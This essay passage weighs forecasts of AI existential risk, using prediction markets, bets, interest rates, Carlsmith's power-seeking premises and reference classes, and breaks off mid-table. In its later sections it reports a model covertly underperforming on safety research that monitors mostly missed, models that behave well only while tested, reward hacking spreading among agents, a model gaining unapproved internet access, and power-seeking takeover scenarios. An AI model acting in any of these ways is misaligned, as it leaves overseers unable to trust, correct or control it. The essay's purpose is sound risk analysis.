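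In November 2025, about 1,700 forecasters gave a combined probability of 1% on jzima's *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (2017), which covers extinction from any cause. In October, 76 forecasters gave 2% on lbiii's *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?* (2024). One person could consistently give both forecasts only if they thought such a collapse had at least a 50% chance of leaving some survivors until 2100.

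*Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024) also had a forecast of 2%, from 142 people. Multiplying this by the LEAP experts' 80% chance of AGI before 2100 gives about 1.6%, again higher than the 1% for extinction from any cause. A year earlier, the Metaculus median for this question was 1.0% and the mean was 13.2%, so a minority must have given very high answers.

Manifold's prices were higher. In 2024, Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines by 2030?* listed two related questions, "Will AI wipe out humanity before the year 2030?" at 7% and "Will AI wipe out humanity by 2030?" at 12%. Yudkowsky wrote the second question so that Manifold will cancel it in 2027 and return the stakes, while traders keep their trading gains or losses. A "yes" buyer can therefore profit while still alive, but only if other traders become more worried. Scrooge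 McDuck writes in *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* that Manifold's extinction prices "trade more like opinion polls".

One Manifold question, *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe …*, comes close to covering both destruction and extreme suffering. It will settle by a poll of experts in 2100 on what probability people in 2023 should have given to AI causing extinction, or "a fate worse than extinction", before 2075. In 2025 it stood at 38%, but only 17 people had traded.

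Even a perfect poll of this kind would understate the risk, because it takes place only if humanity survives. Suppose the risk was equally likely to be 80% or zero, so the right estimate beforehand is 40%. In five out of six worlds where humanity survives, the risk would have been zero. If experts in each surviving world correctly identified the risk it had faced, their average answer would be only 13%.

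### The Ragnarök questions

Metaculus forecasters can also give much higher probabilities of disaster when they answer the question in parts. The Ragnarök series, which began in 2018, asks whether the world's population will fall by at least 10% over any five-year period before 2100, what would cause the fall, and whether it would reach 95%. Multiplying the answers gives a probability for each kind of disaster.

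At one time the forecast on the direct question about extinction was 0.3%, while Metaculus's Ragnarök series implied a 12.16% chance of a 95% fall in population. When Metaculus weighted forecasters by their track records, the series implied a 3.66% chance, nearly all of it from AI.

Part of the gap arises because the forecasts cover different outcomes, since a 95% fall in population would leave about 400 million people alive. In late 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 22% chance that extinction would follow within 20 years of a fall below that number. Multiplying the older figures by 22% gives 2.7% and 0.8%, still about nine and three times the direct forecast.

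The respondents also varied from question to question, and people who find an AI catastrophe plausible may be more likely to answer detailed questions about one. Most of the linked questions apply only if a catastrophe happens, so forecasters will most likely never receive scores for them.

The forecasts in the series are still high. In November 2025, Metaculus listed beside jzima's question a 35% chance of the 10% fall. A month earlier, forecasters had given a 27% chance that, if such a catastrophe occurred, AI would be the cause. Together, these forecasts imply a 9.5% chance of a global catastrophe caused by AI before 2100, nearly twice the LEAP experts' median.

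### Bets paid in advance

Two people can bet on the end of the world if the optimist pays first. *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (Caplan, 2017) gives the terms of one such bet. Caplan, an economist who found Yudkowsky's fear of AI fanciful, announced in January 2017 that he had sent Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control ends the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface, even if AI rules over humanity or torments it.

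To find fair terms, write X for the advance payment, Y for the repayment, T for the number of years and p for the probability that a catastrophe comes first. Let r be the yearly interest rate that lenders would want if everyone were certain to survive. The optimist receives Y with probability 1 − p, so the expected repayment matches the growth of the original stake when

(1 − p) × Y = X(1 + r)^T, which gives Y = X(1 + r)^T / (1 − p).

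At a real interest rate of 2%, $100 grows to $129 in 13 years. A $200 repayment is then fair if p is about 35%, so the terms should suit a pessimist with a higher estimate and an optimist with a lower one.

The same method can't distinguish a 0% risk from a 5% risk by 2100. At 4% interest over 74 years, a fair repayment on $100 is about $1,820 if p is zero and $1,920 if p is 5%. An interest rate of 4.07% instead of 4% would make the same difference. A 5% chance that the borrower's heirs fail to pay for an ordinary reason would too, and over 74 years that chance is surely much higher. If the optimist thinks the heirs are only 50% likely to pay, the fair repayment doubles to about $3,640 even with no risk from AI.

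Caplan sees his bet as mainly a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%, the rate at which $100 would double by 2030 without the bet. If the world ended, his savings would be as useless to him as an uncollected debt, so he only has to compare the repayment with what he could earn elsewhere. Someone who reasons this way could take the optimistic side of the bet even with a high p. Yudkowsky's acceptance is also hard to interpret, because he said he was trying to exploit Caplan's perfect betting record to help save the world.

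Later bets had steeper terms. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reports paying Greg Colbourn $250 for an inflation-adjusted $500 if the world survives until 2030. That would double Caplan's money in under four years, a real return of at least 19% a year. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes a similar bet. A man who puts the yearly risk of extinction at one in ten million paid €10,000, which went to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. Colbourn owes €20,000 plus inflation in January 2028 if he or his heirs are alive. Someone might accept these terms without thinking catastrophe is likely if they think money for such campaigns is far more useful now than later.

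Caplan adds that he has never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy their final years. This is a reasonable challenge to someone nearly certain the world will end by 2030. But a person who puts the chance at 20% sees an 80% chance of having to repay the debt, and can probably borrow from a bank at well below 19%.

### Markets on warning events

Traders can collect winnings after a smaller disaster. Scrooge McDuck set up Manifold questions on AI disasters of different sizes, because wars, plagues and financial crises tend to follow a power law, in which frequency falls steadily as size increases. If AI disasters did the same, forecasters could use the prices for medium-sized ones to help estimate the chance of the largest.

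The result depends heavily on the slope. Suppose traders give a 50% chance of an AI disaster that kills at least a million people. A disaster that killed all 8 billion people would be 8,000 times as large. If the probability falls with the square root of the death toll, the chance of extinction is 0.6%. If it falls with the fourth root, the chance is 5.3%. There have been too few AI disasters to measure the slope, and a system trying to take over might avoid causing any small ones.

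These markets have also attracted few traders. At one point, prices implied a 56% chance that AI would kill at least 10,000 people before 2029 but only a 55% chance that it would kill at least 1,000, although the first probability cannot exceed the second. When so few people trade, one person can move a price with little money. Traders can also exploit vague rules. When a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek became popular, technology shares lost about $1 trillion, and one reader asked whether that would count as a trillion-dollar AI disaster. Some markets, such as a Manifold question about the median in the next ESPAI survey, settle on opinions instead of events.

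*Futarchy, xrisks and near misses* discusses the economist Robin Hanson's proposal to trade tickets for places in a refuge. A ticket is useful during a disaster, so its price should rise when people expect a disaster, even if nobody could collect a bet afterwards. But the price reflects only dangers that the refuge could withstand. A ticket would be worth little against an AI that could find and kill the people inside, and sellers could raise the price by exaggerating how safe the refuge is. The main concern in the essay is that people are irrational about such risks and that markets do little to correct this.

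### Reciprocal scoring

The XPT used reciprocal scoring for its long-range questions. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing skilled forecasters into separate groups and rewarding each person for predicting the other group's median. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to converge on.

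In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested the method on ten questions about topics such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices at the end of the month. They randomly divided 1,284 people into three groups. One group competed for $100 prizes for accuracy, and another for $100 prizes for coming closest to a panel of superforecasters. The researchers awarded the third group's prizes by lottery.

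On the main measure, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the lottery group. The difference between the accuracy and reciprocal groups could easily be due to chance. On another measure, which used each person's full range of forecasts, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the accuracy group but better than the lottery group.

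The people in the reciprocal group had good reason to expect superforecasters to be nearly right about oil prices three weeks ahead, but they would have much less reason to expect this about extinction. In the researchers' model, a forecaster who cares about both the truth and the prize reports a weighted average of their own estimate and what they expect others to say, so reciprocal scoring partly measures what forecasters expect of one another. Suppose a forecaster privately puts the risk at 10%, expects the other group's median to be 1%, and gives the prize three times as much weight as the truth. Her best answer is (10% + 3 × 1%) / 4, or 3.25%.

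To counter expected bias, the paper proposes recruiting people with strong records, whom others will trust. But skilled forecasters disagree widely about AI, as Samotsvety's 25% estimate for a takeover suggests. Forecasters may also hide private knowledge that the other group is unlikely to have. Large groups reduce this problem. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding a piece of information, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%.

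Participants can cheat by arranging their answers with a friend in the other group, so the paper recommends keeping membership anonymous. They can also avoid work by choosing an obvious number. If everyone expects everyone else to say 5% because AI researchers did, saying 5% wins the prize whether or not it is right. The paper shows that one person known to work hard can prevent this, but only if everyone who works hard reaches the same answer. Karger and colleagues acknowledge in their later paper on existential risk that any gains in information might be modest and reach only one to five years ahead.

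### Self-resolving markets

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, describe a market that never needs to learn what happened. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see every earlier forecast and give their own. After each forecast there is a fixed chance that the market ends. The last few people receive a flat fee, and everyone else's payment depends on whether they moved the forecast closer to the final one. If the previous forecast was s, yours is q and the final one is f, your payment is proportional to

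f × log(q/s) + (1 − f) × log((1 − q)/(1 − s)).

A forecaster who raises the forecast from 2% to 5% gains 0.016, using natural logarithms, if the final forecast is 5% and loses 0.012 if it is 2%. If everyone repeats the previous number, they all earn zero.

The final forecaster has seen all the earlier forecasts, so the market can use their answer in place of the true one. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is then an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. The proof requires forecasters to start from the same prior beliefs, reason perfectly and have evidence that is independent of each other's once the true answer is fixed. People who disagree about AI often start from very different assumptions, and many have read the same books and surveys. With such forecasters, the market may measure only how far later forecasters will defer to earlier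 ones, and a group that agreed on a number in advance could push the forecast toward it.

An ordinary market could also settle at its own last price, without the special payment rule. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) calls such a market a bubble with no fundamental value. It describes a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which the organisers settled at final prices because the replications took too long. The market correctly predicted 75% of the outcomes, but its traders had expected the real results to decide their payments, so it didn't test how well a market works when traders know it will settle at its own price.

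### Reading the risk from interest rates

Investors already bet enormous sums on the distant future by lending money. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue, first in an online essay and later in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), that their expectations about AI should show up in real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People who expect to die soon have little reason to save, and neither do people who expect to be far richer. Less saving means higher interest rates. In its simplest form, the rule is

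r = ρ + g/σ,

where r is the real interest rate, g is the growth of consumption and σ measures how willing people are to shift spending between years. The term ρ measures how much they discount the future, including the chance of dying. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, growth of 2% implies a rate of 3%, and growth of 30% from very capable AI implies a rate of 31%.

Actual rates are much lower. The 30-year real rate in the United States was 1.6% at the end of 2022. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin said it was 2.75% on 31 March 2026, the highest in 20 to 25 years. He considers that rate within the historical range and far below what investors would demand if they confidently expected 30% growth within a few decades. He attributes much of the rise since the pandemic to monetary policy.

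The argument is much less informative about a 5% risk. Each percentage point of yearly extinction risk adds about one percentage point to the interest rate. A total risk of 5% by 2100, spread evenly, adds only 0.07 points, and the effects of ordinary economic news can easily hide a change that small. Hubinger's 10% within a decade would add about one point. Low rates are therefore some evidence that investors don't expect a high risk soon, but we can't tell from them whether investors put the risk by 2100 at 1% or 5%.

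There is little evidence that interest rates respond to extinction risk. Chow and colleagues found essentially no direct studies, so they rely on how people behave when their own life expectancy changes. In Malawi, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their expected lives. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. But people can also save more to prepare for a disaster that leaves survivors, so fear of an AI catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity might lower interest rates rather than raise them.

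Economists also disagree about which way rates would move if AI went well. Caleb Maresca's abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), reports a model in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), finds that rates could rise well before the technology arrives because households compete to build up wealth first. Such a rise would look like one caused by fear of extinction.

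*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examined US bond yields before and after 30 dates on which leading companies released AI models, from November 2022 to December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner. Under the simple rule, yields should have risen if faster AI progress means more growth or more danger.

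In Andrews and Farboodi's basic model, the average release corresponds to a fall of 0.049 percentage points in expected yearly growth, or of 0.098 percentage points in the yearly probability of either extinction or unlimited abundance. The second reading is hard to accept because, if all 30 falls were permanent, investors would have had to begin with a yearly probability of at least 2.9%. Andrews and Farboodi also consider explanations that don't involve extinction. AI profits may go to wealthy people who save much of their income, or faster growth may make government debt safer. They can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

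Interest rates are much harder to manipulate than a Manifold price, because hardly anyone could afford to move the US bond market just to influence opinion about AI. But investors who expect extinction can profit from betting that rates will rise only if other investors come to share their fear while there is still time to spend the money.

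## Building the probability from steps and from base rates

A market price or an interest rate doesn't reveal which assumption makes it high or low. Forecasters who multiply the probabilities of separate steps, or who adjust a base rate, show more of their reasoning.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In the best-known step-by-step calculation, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the chance that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. The calculation appears in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he wrote at Open Philanthropy, and Froolow later turned it into a survey.

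The argument concerns "APS" systems, which are advanced, able to plan, and strategically aware. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans to reach objectives, and they accurately model what they could do with more power over people. The worry, called instrumental convergence, is that money, computing power and freedom from shutdown are useful for almost any objective.

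| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 13.5% |
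| 5. This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true, which is why Carlsmith can multiply them.

He based the 65% on his own forecast of AI progress. He gave a 20% chance that the incentives premise is false, because collections of narrow, specialised systems might do most of the useful work. On the third premise, he thought building a system that never seeks power in unintended ways would be very hard, because developers select systems for good behaviour without directly controlling their objectives. But a system only has to behave well in the situations it actually meets, and he expected testing to expose many problems before deployment.

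A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith put the fourth premise at 65% because some careless company or government will probably use dangerous systems if they are tempting to use. He gave the fifth only 40% because damage on that scale is still far from humans losing all power, and society might respond in time. He had thought little about the sixth, which is mostly a moral judgement.

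In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his total to above 10%, without explaining why or giving new probabilities for the premises. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, his written exchange with Nate Soares, he wrote that he had been thinking about revising the fifth premise, because AI that can do a trillion dollars of damage may often be able to take over completely. This may explain the increase, since doubling that premise's probability to 80% would bring the total to 10.3%, but he did not give it as the reason.

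Small changes to several premises change the total a lot. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five gives 0.75 × 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.75 × 0.50 × 0.95, or 12%. Subtracting ten points from each gives 1.8%. Hardly anyone could say with confidence whether a premise about 2070 deserves 55% or 75%, so the model alone isn't enough to determine whether the risk exceeds 5%. Carlsmith's own low and high inputs gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood.

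Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two to the total for power-seeking that doesn't fit the premises, and more for a later deadline. The total also excludes people misusing obedient AI. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* estimates that, if AGI arrives by 2070, the chance of existential catastrophe is about 6% from loss of control and about 12% from all AGI-related causes. Multiplying these by Carlsmith's 65%, which is for a somewhat different kind of AI, gives 3.9% and 7.8%. On those numbers, only the estimate that counts the other causes is above 5%.

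A single chain of steps can also miss some ways of losing control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that multiplying the same list of factors for every mechanism obscures the differences between them. For example, people might gradually and permanently lose power without a civilisation-scale catastrophe. Carlsmith's fourth premise would exclude this case unless the systems also did a trillion dollars of damage.

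### What the evidence of 2025 and 2026 bears on

AI now does much of what the first premise describes, so Carlsmith's 65% for 2070 looks too low. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs that month of VP ≠ VNP, a problem about the limits of efficient computation that had been open since the late 1970s. On planning, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports that, in a test made of real freelance projects, judges considered Fable 5.2's work at least as good as a professional's on 41.3% of them. The best system in October 2025 had managed 2.5%.

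Companies are also acting on the incentives in the second premise. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

A forecaster who treats the first two premises as certain and keeps Carlsmith's other four numbers gets 9.9%, without being any more pessimistic about alignment than Carlsmith was. The early arrival of advanced AI might also justify more pessimism, since Carlsmith had counted 50 years as a long time to make progress on alignment.

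OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports the finding most relevant to the third premise. The company's GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI framed the work as safety research and about 16% when the framing was capabilities research. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this, and the gap grew during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour. The finding weakens Carlsmith's hope that ordinary testing will catch problems early. However, OpenAI associated the drop with the model's ethical doubts about the work, so it is not evidence of power-seeking.

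*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) adapts Carlsmith's premises and adds a precondition that some systems know whether they are in training or in use. Such a system could behave well while developers are testing it and stop doing so once it is in use.

No AI system is known to have done anything close to a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power. But the fourth premise counts the damage from all systems together, so it matters whether bad behaviour spreads. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (November 2026), Sumer Vaid found that among AI agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate get away with it.

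The fifth premise depends on how people respond to early failures. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. The pause was a real response to a small failure, but it was short and involved only one company.

In their exchange, Soares predicted that society would waste such warnings. He pointed to COVID-19, which he called a $10 trillion warning about pandemics, and bet that governments would still not permanently stop risky virus research. Carlsmith replied that the accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island had provoked strong reactions. He thought that if an AI system killed 50 million people before anyone contained it, countries might ban AI research and threaten to bomb each other's computing centres. Soares agreed that such a disaster might be enough, but expected an AI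 able to do so much harm would usually be able to kill everyone.

No experiment can settle the sixth premise. Someone who thinks AI systems would run the future well may reject it while accepting the other five.

### Whether multiplying steps makes the answer too low

Soares agreed with Carlsmith that the risk was at least 5% but thought it was far higher, and he attributed part of the difference to the method. Like Froolow's critics, he pointed out that multiplying middling probabilities for many steps produces a low result whatever the subject. Six steps at 50% each give 1.6%, while three give 12.5%. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. The usual example is a 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination because Trump had to get through six stages.

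The steps may share a cause, in which case each success should raise the probability of the next. Suppose that alignment is hard and institutions are weak in half of the futures a forecaster considers possible, and that each of five steps towards catastrophe then has a 90% chance. In the other half, each step has a 30% chance. Any one step is 60% likely overall, and five steps at 60% give 7.8%. But the correct total is

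(0.9⁵ + 0.3⁵) / 2 = 29.6%.

A forecaster who updates properly would give 60% for the first step, then 75%, 84%, 88% and 89%, because every step that happens is evidence of being in the dangerous half. Few people make adjustments that large by intuition. Soares didn't fully manage it himself, getting 77% from a three-step version of the argument and 69% from a six-step version.

He also objected to treating catastrophe, rather than survival, as the outcome that requires several conditions. One could instead say that humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment is fairly easy, and researchers take it seriously and competently. Multiplying moderate probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% for these conditions gives only a 22.5% chance of survival.

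Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive without all three of these, for example if alignment is so easy that a mediocre effort is enough. He also argued that multiplying probabilities is appropriate when a prediction requires many things to happen, such as a person winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning while a shark eats them. In his view, the task is to find how many separate uncertainties an argument contains and to state any shared cause as a separate premise.

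Carlsmith's three-step version gives 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.20, or 4.6%, close to the six-step total. This agreement is weak support for the total because he deliberately kept his numbers consistent across versions. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) has a similar weakness. It divides p(doom) into four component probabilities, but describes them as rough guesses loosely linked to experts' accounts and overall estimates, so they aren't independent evidence for those estimates.

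A better check is to ask people for the total directly. When superforecasters reviewed Carlsmith's argument in 2023, their medians for the six premises were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%, which multiply to 0.2%. Their median for the whole argument was 1%, five times as high. A group's medians for each premise don't have to multiply to its median for the total, so the fallacy may explain only part of the gap. Even the direct estimate was well below 5%. The superforecasters disagreed with Carlsmith mainly about whether power-seeking AI would do great damage and whether people could stop it.

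### Whether plausible steps make it too high

A chain of steps can also lead people to overestimate the probability, because the representativeness heuristic can make a detailed story persuasive even though each added detail makes it less probable. Carlsmith had some of this doubt about his own argument, which seemed to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspected that such visions are generally wrong. He also noted that the people he discussed AI risk with most were heavily selected for being worried about it.

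Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives some protection against overestimating the risk, because each listed step that might fail lowers the total. But if an argument leaves out a necessary step that has a 50% chance of happening, its total is twice as high as it should be.

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the case for power-seeking AI has such a gap. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are easy to run together:

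- Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue power.
- They are likely to pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

The argument from power-seeking depends on the last claim, but its defenders mostly argue for the weaker ones. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

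A misaligned AI wouldn't necessarily be willing to disempower humanity. One that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but harmless. Thorstad grants that training often produces unintended goals, as when an agent trained to open chests with keys learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. But he argues that such examples mostly involve very simple systems and fall far short of a willingness to disempower humanity. When he asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it said no and gave the right moral reasons.

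Thorstad also criticises a mathematical result by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021). In their model, shutdown leaves an agent in a single state, while staying on leaves several states open. Swapping around the values that the agent gives to these states produces other possible agents, and at least as many of them prefer staying on as prefer shutdown. Thorstad replies that we can learn little about the agent that developers train by counting possible agents. For example, he has many ways to harm an old lady crossing the road and only a few ways to help her, but that doesn't make him likely to harm her.

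His other example is "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. By the same counting argument, most agents would enter Dreamland, so developers could make AI safe by offering it one. If that seems too easy, the counting argument is also a poor guide to whether agents would avoid shutdown.

Thorstad's criticism is strong against anyone who treats power-seeking as nearly certain, but weaker against a 5% estimate. Carlsmith's fourth premise requires only that some deployed systems seek power, not that a wide range of intelligent agents would. Failing to prove that something is likely is also not evidence that its probability is below 5%. And the gap that OpenAI's monitors missed suggests that a model's polite refusal in conversation is weak evidence of what it would do as an agent.

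Thorstad's series of posts *Exaggerating the risks* argues more broadly that leading estimates of existential risk can be far too high and rest on very little evidence. According to an instalment on The Nonlinear Library, a podcast of forum posts, he began with climate change, spent three parts on Carlsmith's report and then turned to biology. In the biology part, he considered estimates of 1.0% to 3.3% for existential catastrophe by 2100 a bit too high. Exaggeration in one field is a reason to examine the others closely, but it can't replace an argument about AI itself.

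### Choosing a reference class

Forecasters who distrust long arguments can start instead from a reference class, a set of past cases that resemble the event in question. They choose the class, count how often its cases ended in the outcome of interest, then adjust for what is different this time. Car insurers can do this with thousands of similar drivers, but *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that existential risk from AI has no reference class.

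In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, which won a prize in an Open Philanthropy contest, Freitas-Groff agrees that superhuman AI is unprecedented but compares it with several looser reference classes. Freitas-Groff collected dozens of estimates and gave less weight to those that were redundant or seemed less plausible. The table shows the results for extinction within 50 years.

| Reference class | Range | Weighted mean | Weighted geometric mean of odds |
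|---|---|---|---|
| Species driven extinct by a newly intelligent or invasive species | 0% to 67% | 6.7% | 0.52% |
| Extinction from a threatening invention | 0.61% to 6.3% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Serious defects in products such as cars and drugs | almost 0% to 58.5% | 2.3% | 0.06% |
| Current AI systems killing 8 billion people | 0% to 0.10% | 0.07% | 0.14% |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids and bioterrorism | 0% to 0.056% | 0.005% | 0.0004% |

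Only the comparison with species has a mean above 5%. Across all the classes, Freitas-Groff's average for extinction by 2070 ranged from about 0.03% to 4%, depending mostly on the averaging rule.

The reference classes give such different starting points because each rests on a different assumption about what AI is. Comparing AI to a species treats it as a rival that may take over the resources people need. Comparing it to an asteroid treats it as a danger with no plans of its own, which probably makes the estimate too low. Comparing it to a defective product treats it as something engineers design and test, but a faulty car has little in common with an AI that resists its makers.

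Choices within a class matter just as much. About half of all species of very large animals died out shortly after humans arrived, so the starting point is 50% if only humans count as an intelligent species. Freitas-Groff knew of no extinctions caused by the other seven living species of great ape, so counting all eight as intelligent divides the 50% by eight, giving 6.25%. Counting all of the roughly 450 primate species gives 0.11%.

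New technologies pose a different problem, since no invention has ever caused human extinction. Freitas-Groff used a standard statistical assumption, a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, to avoid concluding that the risk is zero. After n threatening inventions with no extinction, the estimated chance for the next one is

0.5 / (n + 1).

This is 5% after nine inventions and 0.5% after 99. So a forecaster who thinks that only nuclear weapons and a few other inventions ever posed a comparable threat will start above 5%, and one who counts every technology that frightened people will start far below it. Another common prior, which treats all rates as equally likely at the outset, gives 1/(n + 2), or 9% after nine inventions.

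With 1,000 failed predictions of doomsday as the reference class, the first formula gives an even lower starting point of 0.05%. But that class mixes religious prophecies with technical warnings, and people who take AI risk seriously would say the arguments for it are much better than those for most prophecies. The number of successful predictions is also bound to be zero, because nobody would be left to record one.

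Critics call such disputes "reference class tennis" because each side picks the class that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are still more plausible than others, and that the exercise shows which comparison a high or low estimate depends on.

The same analysis gives much higher figures for AI's control over resources, with averages from about 16% to 26%, based on comparisons such as the share of land humans use and the share of the economy governments spend. These figures are mostly shares, not probabilities of disaster. Freitas-Groff suggests that existential risk, including permanent disempowerment, should fall somewhere between the figures for extinction and those for control, a range that includes 5%.

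### Ord's one in ten

Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* used a much shorter calculation to put the chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI over the next 100 years at 1 in 10. Ord started with about a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at almost every task within a century, which he took to be the view of experts. His total therefore implies about a 20% chance of catastrophe if such AI arrives. He defended that conditional risk by argument, not by counting past cases.

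*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning that his numbers are meant only to show the right order of magnitude. An order-of-magnitude estimate of 1 in 10 covers anything from about 3% to 30%, so it doesn't imply a risk above 5%.

AI was the largest risk on Ord's list, and that ranking may itself be a reason to lower the estimate. When someone ranks many uncertain estimates, the top one is probably there partly because it was overestimated, an effect called the optimizer's curse. *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (titotal, 2026) simulated a researcher ranking 100 threats. In the simulation, threats with ten times the true risk were ten times as rare, and about two thirds of the researcher's estimates fell within a factor of 100 of the truth. The researcher overestimated the top threat by a median factor of 60,000. In one run, the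 researcher gave the top threat a 6.6% chance of destroying humanity, when the true chance was 0.00002%.

Much of this result comes from the assumed distribution of true risks, which starts at one in ten million. Under that assumption, any given threat has only a 1 in 500,000 chance of truly exceeding 5%, so nearly every high estimate must be a mistake. titotal acknowledges that no data exist on the true distribution and that the factor could be orders of magnitude higher or lower. The curse is still a good reason to discount a number that someone guessed while making a list, but it is a weaker reason to discount an estimate backed by specific evidence about AI.

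### What it takes to cross 5%

A forecaster who uses Carlsmith's six premises exceeds 5% if the geometric mean of their probabilities is above about 61%. For someone who regards the first two as settled, the remaining four need to average only 47%. To stay below 5%, this person has to be optimistic about at least one of those four. For example, putting both alignment difficulty and disempowerment at 20%, with Carlsmith's figures for the other two, gives 2.5%.

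A forecaster who starts from a base rate needs evidence strong enough to move it. The rule for updating is

new odds = old odds × how many times likelier the evidence is if catastrophe is coming than if it isn't.

Someone who starts from the species comparison, at 6.7%, is already above 5%. Someone who starts from Freitas-Groff's higher overall average of 3.75% would reach 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, with evidence that is 1.4 times more likely if catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. The evidence would have to be over 160 times more likely for someone who starts from the lower average of 0.032%, and nearly 1,000 times for someone who starts from the known extinction threats.

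If a forecaster thinks OpenAI's finding about covert underperformance is twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one, the finding would raise an estimate of 3.75% to 7.2%, but an estimate of 0.032% only to 0.064%. To pass 5%, someone who starts that low would need evidence that is much harder to explain in a safe world, such as deployed systems repeatedly trying to take power and people failing to stop them.

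## How far these forecasts can be trusted

Judging how strongly a piece of evidence points to catastrophe takes skill, and the usual test of that skill is how accurate a forecaster's earlier forecasts were. The XPT included questions about the near future partly for this reason. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers.

### The XPT's short-range questions

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) compares forecasters' accuracy on 38 questions about bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI progress. Superforecasters were almost exactly as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median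 participant, which is like the gap between an average performer and someone at the 3rd percentile.

Skill or knowledge therefore helped, but individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than their individual forecasts. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule. Metaculus had earlier found that its combined forecasts on AI questions clearly beat naive baselines.

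Both groups badly underestimated AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the results that AI went on to achieve.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
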